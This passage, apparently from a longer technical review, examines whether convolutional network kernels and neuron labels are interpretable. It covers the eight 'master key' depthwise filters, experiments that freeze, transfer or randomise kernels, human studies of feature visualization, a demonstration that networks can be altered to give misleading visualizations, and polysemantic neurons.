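The researchers chose the eight shapes by a greedy search on ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. Starting with all 50, they measured the accuracy without each shape in turn and discarded the one whose removal lowered it least. They repeated this until none remained. Accuracy barely changed until about ten shapes were left, then began to drop sharply at around eight. They then took the ten best shapes, sampled four more around each, and searched again to get the final set. A separate search on the smaller Pico version produced a similar set.

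The accuracy of the altered networks on ImageNet, without any retraining, was as follows:

| Network | Original | 50 evenly spaced shapes | 25 evenly spaced | 10 evenly spaced | 8 from the search | 8 random kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny (6,624 kernels) | 83.0% | 75.4% | 66.9% | 1.0% | 76.7% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge (49,632 kernels) | 86.3% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 2.0% | 82.8% | 0.09% |
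| HorNet Tiny (11,488 kernels) | 82.3% | 79.4% | 78.3% | 66.3% | 76.0% | 0.96% |

Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would give 0.1% accuracy, so the ConvNeXt networks perform at about chance with eight random kernels. Ten evenly spaced shapes are almost as bad, even though they come from the same autoencoder. Evidently a trained ConvNeXt needs certain shapes, and the search found a set that includes them.

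Babaiee and colleagues conclude that learned kernels are predominantly scaled and shifted versions of the eight shapes, but the table supports a weaker claim. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the error rose from 17.0% to 23.3%, so the network uses kernel details that the eight shapes leave out. The eight shapes also fit their own model family better than others. They did better than 25 evenly spaced shapes in the ConvNeXt V2 networks but worse in HorNet Tiny.

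Next, the researchers trained new networks whose depthwise kernels were frozen copies of the eight shapes. In the depthwise layers, only the bias terms were trained. They argue that a trainable scale a is unnecessary because the pointwise layer that follows can apply it, though ConvNeXt's layer normalization makes this only approximately true.

These networks were almost as accurate as normal ones. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for the version with trainable kernels and 82.9% for that version with extra pre-training. The Pico version reached 80.2% and the Large version 85.4%. HorNet Tiny reached 81.8%, compared with 82.3% for the normal version.

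On small datasets, the frozen kernels did much better than trainable ones. They raised the accuracy of a small ConvNeXt from 66.0% to 77.7% when it was trained on 2,040 photographs of flowers, and from 36.3% to 66.4% when it was trained on 3,680 photographs of pets. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the frozen version was slightly worse (96.3% against 96.9%). A few thousand photographs may be too few to teach a network these shapes, which would explain why supplying them helps and why the ConvMixer trained on little data had unstructured kernels.

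High accuracy with frozen kernels is weaker evidence about trained networks than the replacement test, because the rest of the network can adapt to the frozen kernels. In earlier experiments by Gavrikov and Keuper, it adapted even to random ones. Babaiee and colleagues tried eight random kernels only in networks that were already trained, so their results don't show how much better the eight shapes are than random kernels for training.

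### The eight shapes as smoothed differences

Lindeberg and colleagues asked whether the eight shapes have simple formulas. They drew on scale-space theory, the study in computer vision of how an image changes as it is increasingly blurred. In this theory, a Gaussian is the natural kernel for blurring, and differences between neighbouring values of the blurred image are the natural way to detect change.

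Let T be a version of the Gaussian made for a grid of pixels, and let its width σ be measured in pixels. Each of the eight shapes is then close to one of these:

| Shapes | Formula | What the kernel computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | T(m+1, n) − T(m, n), and the same for the other three directions | The difference between two neighbouring positions, after a slight blur |
| 5 and 6 | ½[T(m+1, n) − T(m−1, n)], and the vertical version | The difference between the two sides of a position, after a blur |
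| 7 | A single 1 in the centre, minus γ∇²T | The value at a position, sharpened against its neighbours |
| 8 | T | A slight blur |

Here ∇²T at each position is the sum of the four neighbouring values in T minus four times the value at that position, and γ sets the strength of the sharpening.

To check these formulas, the researchers measured how far each kernel spreads in each direction. For a kernel h, the horizontal spread is the variance of horizontal position, with each position weighted by the size of the weight there:

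$$V_x = \frac{\sum x^2\,|h(x,y)|}{\sum |h(x,y)|} - \left(\frac{\sum x\,|h(x,y)|}{\sum |h(x,y)|}\right)^2 .$$

The vertical spread V<sub>y</sub> is defined the same way, with y in place of x. For the horizontal derivative of a Gaussian of width σ, V<sub>x</sub> is 2σ² and V<sub>y</sub> is σ², so V<sub>x</sub> should be twice V<sub>y</sub>. For shape 5, which compares left and right, the measured values were 3.85 and 1.85, a ratio of 2.08.

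Small stray weights near a kernel's edge inflate this measure because it multiplies them by the square of their distance. The researchers therefore also used a version that gives the central weights more influence, and chose each σ so that the ideal kernel had the same weighted spread as the learned shape. The resulting widths range from about 0.5 to 1.1 pixels. Almost all the large weights are in the middle of the 7×7 grid. In shape 8, for example, the centre weight is 0.92, its four neighbours are about 0.15, and the rest lie between −0.05 and −0.01.

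Shape 8 is also the most common. When Lindeberg and colleagues matched each of the 6,624 depthwise kernels of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny to its nearest ideal shape, 4,176 were closest to shape 8 and 915 to shape 7. Both shapes are essentially a single dot, so about 77% of the kernels mostly return a multiple of the value at the centre, plus a multiple of the average over the whole window if the offset b is not zero. These kernels are easy to describe, but many do little spatial processing, leaving most of the network's computation to the pointwise layers.

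Describing a kernel's shape makes it interpretable only in a weak sense, because the kernel could look the same whether its channel responded to bright lines, fur or wheels. Replacing the kernel with its nearest shape tests only whether the shape describes the weights accurately.

The shapes line up with the rows and columns of the grid, and none is diagonal. In principle, a network can build a diagonal edge detector from the horizontal and vertical ones, as a pointwise layer did with kernels A and B in the earlier example. Lindeberg and colleagues point out that this works only loosely in a depthwise network, because each kernel applies to a different channel. Adding a vertical edge in one channel to a horizontal edge in another produces a diagonal edge only if the two channels represent the same thing.

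They then tested the formulas by replacing each depthwise kernel in a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the closest scaled and shifted version of an ideal kernel, without retraining the network. Its ImageNet accuracy was 65.70%, against 82.79% for the original. Five other ways of choosing the widths gave between 60.97% and 63.96%. In the same kind of test, the eight learned shapes had given 76.7%, 11 percentage points more than the formulas.

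The gap almost disappeared when the researchers froze the ideal kernels and trained the other weights. Accuracy then averaged 82.54% over three runs, against 82.69% with the eight learned shapes and 82.79% with trainable kernels. Training the widths of the ideal kernels as well raised the 82.54% to 82.61%. These networks still depended on earlier training, because the researchers gave each channel the ideal shape that its kernel most resembled in a finished network and started the remaining weights from a pre-trained copy. The 82.54% result is therefore evidence that a good network can be built from these simple kernels, but the 65.70% result better indicates how closely the formulas describe the trained kernels.

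## Experiments that freeze, move or randomise kernels

Researchers test how much a network depends on its kernels by copying them into another network, leaving them at random values throughout training, or overwriting them in a trained network. One early experiment of this kind led to the view that the kernels of deep layers are specialised for the network's task.

### Copying whole layers

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested how deep in a network features stop being useful for other tasks. They split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves, A and B, and trained a copy of AlexNet on each. They then copied the first few layers of the A network into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random starting values. They considered the copied layers general if the new network matched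 the 62.5% accuracy of the network trained wholly on B, and at least partly specific to A if it did worse.

Freezing layers can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the task. As a control, the researchers therefore froze layers from the B network itself. Accuracy held with one or two frozen layers but dropped with three to six, most of all with four or five. In the original network, neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during training, and new upper layers could not learn to fit the frozen ones equally well. The researchers call this "fragile co-adaptation".

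The first two layers of the A network transferred almost perfectly. After that the loss in accuracy grew, reaching 8 percentage points when only the last of the eight layers was new. The researchers then made the two tasks as different as they could, with 551 categories of man-made things in one and 449 of natural things in the other, and the loss reached 25 points. Many people concluded that deep kernels are specialised.

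The experiment is weaker evidence about kernels than about deep layers in general, partly because AlexNet's last three layers are dense. From the control, Yosinski and colleagues attributed most of the loss at convolutional layers 3 to 5 to broken co-adaptation. Specialised features were the main cause only at layers 6 and 7, which are dense. They report this control for the random halves but not for the man-made and natural ones, so it is unclear how much of the 25 points comes from specialisation.

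### Copying only the spatial kernels

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee and colleagues repeated the split between man-made and natural things with ConvNeXt Tiny. They copied only the depthwise kernels from the network trained on man-made things, froze them, and trained all the other weights, including the pointwise layers, on natural things.

| Depthwise kernels | Accuracy on natural things |
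|---|---|
| Trained normally | 86.9% |
| Copied from the man-made network | 86.9% |
| Copied and shuffled across all layers | 86.2% |
| Copied from the first three layers only and reused in all the others | 86.9% |

Shuffling can move a kernel from the third layer to an unrelated channel in the fifteenth, yet it lowered performance by only 0.7 points. The shape of a depthwise kernel is therefore weak evidence of its channel's role, because the same shape works nearly as well elsewhere. This may be partly because most kernels in this family of networks are close to a single dot, so shuffling often replaces one dot with another.

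These results don't contradict those of 2014, because the two experiments moved different sets of weights. Yosinski and colleagues froze whole filters, which fixed both the spatial patterns and how channels combine. In the ConvNeXt experiment, the network could still learn new combinations of channels at every layer, and those combinations determine what each channel represents.

Babaiee and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Its blocks have a 3×3 convolution between two pointwise ones. The researchers copied all 49 convolutional layers, including the pointwise ones, from a network trained on man-made things and froze them for a task with natural things. The network kept 92.5% of its accuracy. A network that started at 80%, for example, would drop to 74%. So even the channel mixing that ResNet-50 had learned was largely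 reusable on the new task.

Smaller residual networks kept much less, and the 18-layer version did almost as badly as AlexNet. Babaiee and colleagues argue that this is the opposite of what the specialisation theory predicts, because if deep layers specialise, they should do so more in networks with more layers and higher accuracy. They also reversed the procedure on ResNet-18, freezing layers from the end of the network backwards and training the early ones. By the reasoning used in 2014, the result would mean that the late layers are general and the early ones specialised. Losses in such experiments seem to depend partly on how easily the remaining layers can adapt.

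### Kernels from other datasets

Babaiee and colleagues also copied depthwise kernels between networks trained on quite different images. They trained separate copies of ConvNeXt Femto, a very small ConvNeXt, on ImageNet and on each of six other datasets. For each target dataset, they took the kernels from one of these networks, froze them, and trained the other weights from scratch. A network with copied kernels benefits from an earlier round of training, so they compared it with one whose frozen kernels came from a network trained on the target dataset itself. The table shows some of the results, with the size of each training set in brackets.

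| Target dataset | Normal training | Own kernels, frozen | Kernels from ImageNet (1.2 million) | Kernels from sketches (50,000) | Kernels from flowers (2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food (75,000) | 87.6% | 87.3% | 87.6% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| Sketches (50,000) | 66.6% | 66.6% | 67.1% | – | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 96.9% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| STL-10, animals and vehicles (5,000) | 80.4% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 84.6% | 79.3% |
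| Pets (4,000) | 36.3% | 52.4% | 56.0% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Flowers (2,000) | 66.0% | 69.1% | 73.2% | 71.4% | – |

The size of the source dataset mattered more than its subject. Across all pairs, kernels from a larger dataset did at most 0.1 points worse than the target's own, while kernels from a smaller dataset always did worse, by up to 9.1 points. Kernels learned from drawings helped a network recognise cats and dogs, but kernels learned from cats and dogs hurt the network for drawings. If the kernels were specialised to their subject, both transfers should have hurt.

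Dataset size doesn't fully explain the results. On pets, kernels from 50,000 sketches did better than kernels from ImageNet, which has more than twenty times as many images, including many of dogs. The source network also mattered. ImageNet kernels from the larger ConvNeXt Tiny raised accuracy on pets to 67.0%, and those from HorNet Tiny, a different design, gave 60.3%. Both networks have more kernels than Femto, so the researchers put each network's kernels in order and used only as many as Femto needed, starting from the first. As a result, most kernels ended up in a different layer from the one they came from.

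Reusing a network's own kernels also improved results. The first pets network reached 36.3%, while a second network with the same kernels frozen in place reached 52.4%. The first network had evidently learned useful kernels despite its low score, which suggests that on small datasets the difficulty lies in training the spatial and channel weights at the same time.

### Whether the channel weights are specialised

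If the spatial kernels are general, any specialisation must be in the pointwise weights. Babaiee and colleagues tested this by freezing copied pointwise weights and training the depthwise kernels. Their control failed because accuracy fell even when the copied weights were the network's own, from 87.6% to 63.6% on food and from 66.6% to 47.7% on sketches. It rose only on pets, from 36.3% to 43.6%.

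If a network can't reuse its own weights in a test, the test doesn't show whether another task could reuse them. The researchers acknowledge this and suspect that fragile co-adaptation caused the failure. The depthwise kernels that the networks learned around the frozen weights looked noisy, which the researchers take as a sign that training had not converged properly.

The experiments rule out specialisation for the shapes of depthwise kernels, at least between these kinds of photographs and drawings, but not in general. For the weights that combine channels, the best evidence is the 7.5% loss in ResNet-50, but without a control it is unclear whether specialisation or co-adaptation caused it.

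### Training with random kernels

Kernels that transfer so easily may not need to be learned at all. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper trained standard networks with every spatial kernel frozen at its random starting value. Only the pointwise layers and other remaining weights could learn. The outcome depended on whether the design had a pointwise layer after its spatial convolutions:

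| Networks | Loss on CIFAR-10 | Loss on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| With pointwise layers after the spatial ones (such as ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2) | 1.6 to 1.9 points | 3.21 to 8.19 points |
| Without them (such as ResNet-18) | At least 16 points | 35.34 points (ResNet-18) |

The lemma about pointwise layers explains the difference, since only networks with such layers can combine random kernels into useful ones. In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues froze three or more layers of AlexNet at random values, and accuracy fell to near chance. AlexNet's lack of pointwise layers may explain this result, though they warned that other settings might have worked better.

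Normalization and ReLU steps interfere with this recombination in standard networks. Gavrikov and Keuper avoided them by placing a pointwise layer directly after each of the widened spatial layers described earlier, and they varied the widening factor E. With C channels in and C out, each k×k filter has Ck² weights. The pointwise layer can combine E·C random filters, and these combinations include every possible filter once E·C reaches Ck², which happens at E = k², or 9 for 3×3 kernels. A layer with frozen random kernels can then represent anything that an ordinary layer can.

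The results on ImageNet, from single runs of an 18-layer residual network, fit this calculation:

| Pointwise layers added | Random kernels, frozen | Kernels trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.85% | 72.60% |
| E = 1 | 61.28% | 71.82% |
| E = 8 | 71.30% | 71.88% |
| E = 64 | 72.46% | 71.94% |

Most of the recovery happens by E = 8. On CIFAR-10, the 20-layer network with frozen random kernels reached 91.89% accuracy at E = 128, against 91.60% for the original network with trained kernels. The gap is about as large as the variation between runs, so this is better described as a tie. The frozen version did beat the widened network with trainable kernels, which reached 91.39%. Gavrikov and Keuper think that fixing the kernels prevents overfitting, since trained kernels in the last layers tend to collapse into a few repeated patterns, and combinations of random kernels do this less.

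In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) replaced each convolution in residual networks with a depthwise layer and a pointwise layer, then froze one kind of layer at random values and trained the other. Networks that trained only the pointwise layers, which mix channels, performed nearly as well as fully trained ones, while those that trained only the spatial kernels did far worse. The comparison is uneven because the pointwise layers have more weights, about seven times as many with 64 output channels and 3×3 kernels.

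The choice of frozen kernels still mattered. Each input channel normally had its own nine random kernels. Accuracy fell a long way when the researchers gave every channel the same nine, and further when every kernel simply averaged the 3×3 window. The networks failed completely when the kernels only copied the central value, which moved no information between positions.

Cazenavette and colleagues explain that random kernels succeed because a large set of unrelated ones covers everything from coarse to fine patterns, and the pointwise weights select what is useful. This can't fully explain the results for the shared kernels. If nothing non-linear comes in between, nine random 3×3 kernels can be combined into any 3×3 kernel, whether or not other channels use the same nine. Sharing them then does not limit what the network can represent, so the drop must come from how well it trains.

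The researchers also tried a task that depends entirely on position. They scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way and trained networks to put them back. Networks with frozen random kernels did almost as well as fully trained ones.

### What trained kernels have that random ones lack

Gavrikov and Keuper tested kernel sizes from 3×3 to 9×9 on CIFAR-10 and found that frozen random kernels fell further behind trained ones as size grew, although a large enough E closed the gap at every size. By the calculation above, covering every 9×9 filter takes E = 81, compared with 9 for 3×3 filters. Trained 9×9 kernels also vary mostly in the middle and hardly at all near the edges, while random kernels and their combinations vary equally everywhere.

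Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, measured how much each of the k² weights varies across all the kernels in a trained layer and how strongly each pair of weights varies together. They then drew new random kernels with the same variances and covariances, and showed that these statistics account for most of the benefit of training large depthwise kernels.

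These statistics were similar enough across networks that the researchers could replace them with a formula that needs no trained network. Let p and q be two positions in the kernel, measured from its centre. The covariance of the weights at p and q is

$$\Sigma_{p,q} = \tfrac12\big[(g(p)+g(q))\,g(p-q) - g(p)\,g(q)\big], \qquad g(x) = e^{-|x|^2/2s},$$

where differences between positions wrap around at the kernel's edge and s grows with the layer's depth. If s is 1, the weight at the centre has a variance of 0.5, a direct neighbour has 0.42, and a weight three steps away has 0.01. The centre and its neighbour have a correlation of 0.40. The formula therefore produces smooth random blobs near the middle of the kernel, which spread out in deeper layers. (A computer has to adjust the numbers slightly before it can draw from them.)

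The table shows ImageNet accuracy after 50 rounds of training. "Plain" kernels are independent random numbers, and "structured" ones come from the formula, using the better of two settings for s.

| Network | Plain, then trained | Plain, frozen | Structured, frozen | Structured, then trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 75.99% | 64.17% | 75.21% | 77.11% |
| ConvNeXt Atto | 69.96% | 51.43% | 64.52% | 68.06% |
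| ConvMixer, 512 channels, 12 layers | 67.03% | 60.47% | 64.43% | 67.41% |
| ConvMixer, 1,024 channels, 32 layers | 72.18% | 64.94% | 73.12% | 74.98% |

Freezing plain random kernels lowered ConvNeXt Tiny's accuracy by 12 points, and using structured random kernels instead recovered 11 of them. In the largest ConvMixer, frozen structured kernels did better than plain kernels that were trained. The smallest network, ConvNeXt Atto, still lost 5 points with frozen structured kernels, so learned kernels matter more where there are few channels to combine. The formula for generating structured kernels also worked poorly for 3×3 kernels, which have little room for structure.

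These figures provide a comparison missing from the experiments with copied kernels. Plain random kernels lowered ConvNeXt Tiny's accuracy by 12 points, so the copied kernels that did not lower it must contain something useful. Much of this seems to be smoothness and a concentration of weight near the centre, which kernels from any trained network can provide. That would explain why shuffling the copied kernels did so little harm. It also fits the finding that networks can train their other weights while using frozen copies of the eight master key filters, whose large weights are nearly all in the middle.

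*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, 2023) modelled the channel weights in each layer of a trained network as random draws from a distribution whose covariance describes which combinations of inputs the layer emphasises. Image classifiers with weights newly sampled from these distributions performed about as well as the trained networks. The covariances had low rank, so the weights varied along only a few directions. On this account, a layer's neurons are interchangeable samples, and the way to understand the layer is to study the directions they share instead of the individual neurons. This is hard to reconcile with case studies in which single neurons have specific functions, though a population of samples can still include some that resemble curve detectors.

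### Resetting layers in a finished network

In all these experiments, the rest of the network could adapt to the altered kernels. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) prevented this by resetting one layer of a trained network and measuring the network's accuracy with no further training. They reset the layer either to the random values it had at the start of training or to new random values.

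In a small dense network trained to recognise handwritten digits, resetting any layer to new random values reduced accuracy to guessing. Resetting a layer to its original random values was just as harmful in the first layer but did little damage in the others. The trained weights of those later layers were thus hardly better than their starting values, but the network still depended on their particular starting values because the other layers had adjusted to them during training.

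Convolutional networks behaved similarly. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the late layers could be reset to their initial values with little loss of accuracy, but the early layers could not. In residual networks, the sensitive layers were spread throughout, with a group near the start of each stage, where the feature maps change size. Many other blocks could even be given new random weights with little loss, probably because a block's output is small compared with the input it is added to.

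The effect of resetting layers depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. Zhang and colleagues reset residual blocks one at a time, except the first in each stage. This raised the average error from 31.7% to 32.4% in a 152-layer network trained on ImageNet, and from 34.7% to 38.5% in a 50-layer one. These error rates are high because the researchers trained without batch normalization or weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but they saw similar patterns with them.

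A layer that tolerates a reset on its own isn't necessarily redundant. When the researchers reset all the tolerant layers at once, accuracy collapsed. By choosing which layers to reset, for example every other block, they could reset about half without that collapse. So if changing one layer has little effect when testing a circuit, it may be only because other layers compensated.

### What a single kernel can still mean

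A ResNet-18 with its spatial kernels frozen at random values scored 72.46% on ImageNet and worked as well as a normal one. An individual kernel therefore need not have a recognisable pattern or mean anything by itself. In this network, each kernel's role depends entirely on the pointwise weights that follow it.

Training shapes the merged kernels through the pointwise weights, even when the raw kernels are random. Gavrikov and Keuper plotted the merged 9×9 kernels from the first layer of their frozen networks. As E increased, these came to resemble trained kernels, though they never became as sharp. The variety of patterns among them, measured by entropy, also fell from near-random levels to slightly below that of the original network. A network's merged kernels may therefore be interpretable even when its raw kernels are not.

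Someone who believes that kernels are meaningful can also reply that a normally trained network may rely on its learned kernels even though training can succeed without them. Tests on trained networks support this reply. The accuracy of trained ConvNeXt V2 networks fell to chance when their depthwise kernels were replaced with eight random ones, although networks of the same general type learn reasonably well when trained with frozen random kernels. The evidence is stronger still for networks without pointwise layers, such as ResNet-18, where random kernels lowered accuracy by 35 points even when the rest of the network could adapt.

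The reply doesn't show that the kernels are understandable, because a network can depend on weights that are noise. Some layers, for example, tolerated being reset to their own starting values but not to new random ones. The experiments with random kernels also don't count against the curve detectors in InceptionV1, because those detectors' weights rotate with the orientation of the curve, and independent random numbers would not do that.

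## Tests of neuron labels and of the circuits built on them

Researchers explain a kernel between two hidden neurons using labels they have given those neurons. If either label is wrong, their explanation of a positive weight from a "wheel detector" to a "car detector" is wrong too, even though the weight itself is exact. Longer circuits are more likely to include a wrong label. If 80% of labels were right and the mistakes fell at random, both labels would be right for 64% of connections, and all four would be right for only 41% of four-neuron chains.

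Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues object that feature visualization only moves the difficulty from weights to features. This objection can be tested, because someone with a good label for a neuron should be able to predict how it responds to new pictures.

### How well people predict a neuron's response

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on hidden layers, with 10 people in one experiment and 23 in another. Participants looked at reference images for one neuron of InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The references were either feature visualizations or the ImageNet photographs with the most extreme responses. The researchers had included the ImageNet photographs only as a baseline, but participants chose correctly more often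 with them (92%, against 82% with feature visualizations) and answered almost four seconds faster.

When people saw only one reference image, their scores fell to 73% if it was a photograph and 65% if it was a visualization. People with experience of these networks did no better than others. Scores were slightly higher for neurons chosen for their clear visualizations than for random ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

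This test was easy because one of the two photographs came from the top of the neuron's activation range and the other from the bottom. It also couldn't show whether people knew which part of a picture the neuron responded to. A photograph of a dog doesn't reveal whether a neuron responds to the eye or to the whole face, but supporters of feature visualization claim that their images do reveal this.

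Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and covered part of each with a square of an averaged colour, such as grey-brown. One square covered the area where it reduced the neuron's response most, and the other covered the area where it reduced the response least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the neuron more.

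| Reference images | Correct in 2020 (which photograph?) | Correct in 2021 (which covered copy?) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Feature visualizations | 82% | 67% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

In the 2021 test, feature visualizations raised the score by seven points, about as much as photographs did. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63% without any reference images. The two researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. The square used to cover part of each copy may not fit the part of the image that matters. Still, the result is a problem for circuits whose explanation depends on fine distinctions, such as a neuron that responds to a neck on one particular side of a head.

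The same group then tested whether larger and newer networks are easier to label. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the 2020 task on nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million weights. They drew 84 neurons at random from each network. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

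People given photographs as references scored about 80% on every network. Scores did not improve with more weights or more training images, even when the training set grew from about a million images to 400 million. ConvNeXt and a vision transformer scored slightly below InceptionV1, the oldest network in the comparison. ConvNeXt's depthwise kernels have some of the clearest shapes of any network, so recognisable kernels do not guarantee neurons that are easy to label.

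A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks had clearer feature visualizations than the ordinary version, although photographs still helped people more than the visualizations did. In the surveys, robust networks had more varied kernels, so their kernels were harder to summarise. Readable kernels and readable neurons may therefore require different kinds of training.

The researchers also made the task harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones at the 99th percentile of the neuron's responses, which still activate it more than almost all others do. Scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs and came close to guessing when they were feature visualizations. Neurons that were easy to predict with the most extreme photographs were not always easy to predict with the less extreme ones.

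A kernel multiplies every value of its input channel, including the moderate ones, so a label that fits only the strongest responses may describe a small part of what passes through the connection.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) suggests that the problem extends beyond convolutional networks. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers, then asked 377 people to predict where in a new image a feature would respond, or to describe what it represented. Large general-purpose models were harder to interpret than models of the same size trained only to classify labelled images, and a model's interpretability did not correlate with its performance on other tasks.

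### Networks built to produce false labels

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a network's feature visualizations can be unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They altered InceptionV1 so that the visualization of a neuron that responds to feathers showed something else, such as a donut.

Their method relies on the fact that the optimisation starts from random noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. A small added classifier, E, can therefore tell the two apart, giving 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by feature visualization. The altered neuron A combines this signal with an existing donut detector D and feather detector F. With k as a large constant, the circuit computes

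$$B=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE),\qquad C=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big),\qquad A=B+C .$$

With k = 100, for example:

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic image resembling a donut | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Neuron A detects feathers in photographs, but during feature visualization a switch leaves open only the path from a donut detector, so the procedure draws a donut. The researchers altered every neuron in the last layer this way, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. In this case, the weights are better evidence than a label based on the visualization, since someone who traced them back from A would find the donut detector and the switch.

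A second method needs no classifier. Feature visualizations usually push a neuron's activation far beyond any value that a photograph produces. The researchers added units with a bias so negative that they output zero for all photographs and switch on only at these extreme values. In a ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 neurons in one layer almost identical and left the accuracy unchanged.

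Both tricks require tampering with the network, so they don't show that ordinary visualizations are wrong. To check those, Geirhos and colleagues generated an image for each class in the last layer of an unaltered InceptionV1 and compared its pattern of activations throughout the network with the patterns for photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

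The visualizations' similarity scores stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the early and middle layers, a synthetic cat produced activations about as different from a real cat's as a photograph of an airplane would. The test covered last-layer neurons, whose correct labels are known, so it is less direct evidence about the simple patterns that visualizations show for early neurons such as curve detectors.

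### What a maximum can and cannot reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what feature visualization can guarantee. They treat a neuron as a function f from images to numbers and assume that the method works perfectly, finding the images with the highest and lowest responses and the values of those responses. They then ask how well anyone could predict f(x) for another image x.

Always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest values guarantees an error of at most half the range. The researchers proved that, for neural networks in general, no other strategy can guarantee a smaller worst-case error. For any neuron, another possible neuron has the same two extreme images and values but responses that make the prediction fail. No strategy is guaranteed to predict even whether a response is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

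Narrowing the class of functions helps less than one might expect. The impossibility still holds for functions that only ever increase and for linear functions of two or more inputs. A small example shows why. Take two neurons that each have two inputs between 0 and 1:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=0.9x_1+0.1x_2,\qquad g(x_1,x_2)=0.1x_1+0.9x_2 .$$

The linear neurons f(x, y) = 0.9x + 0.1y and g(x, y) = 0.1x + 0.9y, with inputs between 0 and 1, both have their minimum, 0, at (0, 0) and their maximum, 1, at (1, 1), so perfect visualizations of the two would be identical. But at (1, 0), f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. The weights distinguish the neurons, while the visualization shows only that both inputs have positive weights. For a linear neuron whose inputs have known meanings, as in the first layer, the weights are a complete description, unlike the visualization.

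The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that trained neurons resemble the examples that make prediction fail. Participants in the human studies did better than chance. The theorem also leaves out other evidence. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods. The case for curve detectors already follows this advice, because it also draws on photographs, drawn curves and a hand-written circuit. Most neurons in a circuit diagram have been examined much less closely.

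### Twenty-five connections in one weight

A correct label can still be of little use if the neuron is polysemantic. Olah and colleagues give the example of two connected neurons with five meanings each. The 25 connections between those meanings all share a single weight (or, in a convolution, a single kernel).

Suppose the weight is 0.4 and the earlier neuron responds to cat faces, car fronts and three other things. A researcher can't tell from the weight whether the network needs the link from cat faces, the link from car fronts, or neither. The researcher also can't remove one link and keep the others, because changing the weight changes all 25 links at once.

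When neurons have several meanings each, the possible connections between meanings can outnumber the weights. If 100 neurons with five meanings each feed 100 more of the same kind, there are 500 × 500 = 250,000 possible connections between meanings, but a pointwise layer has only 10,000 weights. The network can't set all the connections independently, so some will be side effects of others unless different neurons' weights happen to cancel them.

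Cancellation can make a single weight misleading in a different way. Suppose a layer represents a cat by activating neurons 1 and 2, and a car by activating neurons 1 and 3. A later neuron has weights of 1, 1 and −1 from neurons 1, 2 and 3.

| Object | Neuron 1 (weight 1) | Neuron 2 (weight 1) | Neuron 3 (weight −1) | Input to later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

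Neuron 1 responds to cats and cars and has a positive weight to a later neuron. The later neuron detects only cats because neuron 3 cancels the effect of cars, but someone looking at neuron 1 alone would expect cars to excite the later neuron. The car detector in InceptionV1 that spreads its signal over dog neurons creates the same kind of problem for anyone interpreting the next layer.

Researchers have tried several ways to separate a polysemantic neuron's meanings. *PURE* (2024) splits a neuron according to the circuits that feed it, on the assumption that its inputs for cats and for cars should come through different circuits. Hamblin and colleagues separated the terrier and cylinder circuits in AlexNet in a similar way. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) changes the network itself, replacing one polysemantic channel with several that each respond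 to one concept. Researchers could then label individual channels again.

### Sparse autoencoders and the weights between features

A sparse autoencoder leaves the network unchanged and looks for combinations of neurons that are easier to label. In an image network, the channels at one position of the map form a list of activations x, which the autoencoder approximates as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i ,$$

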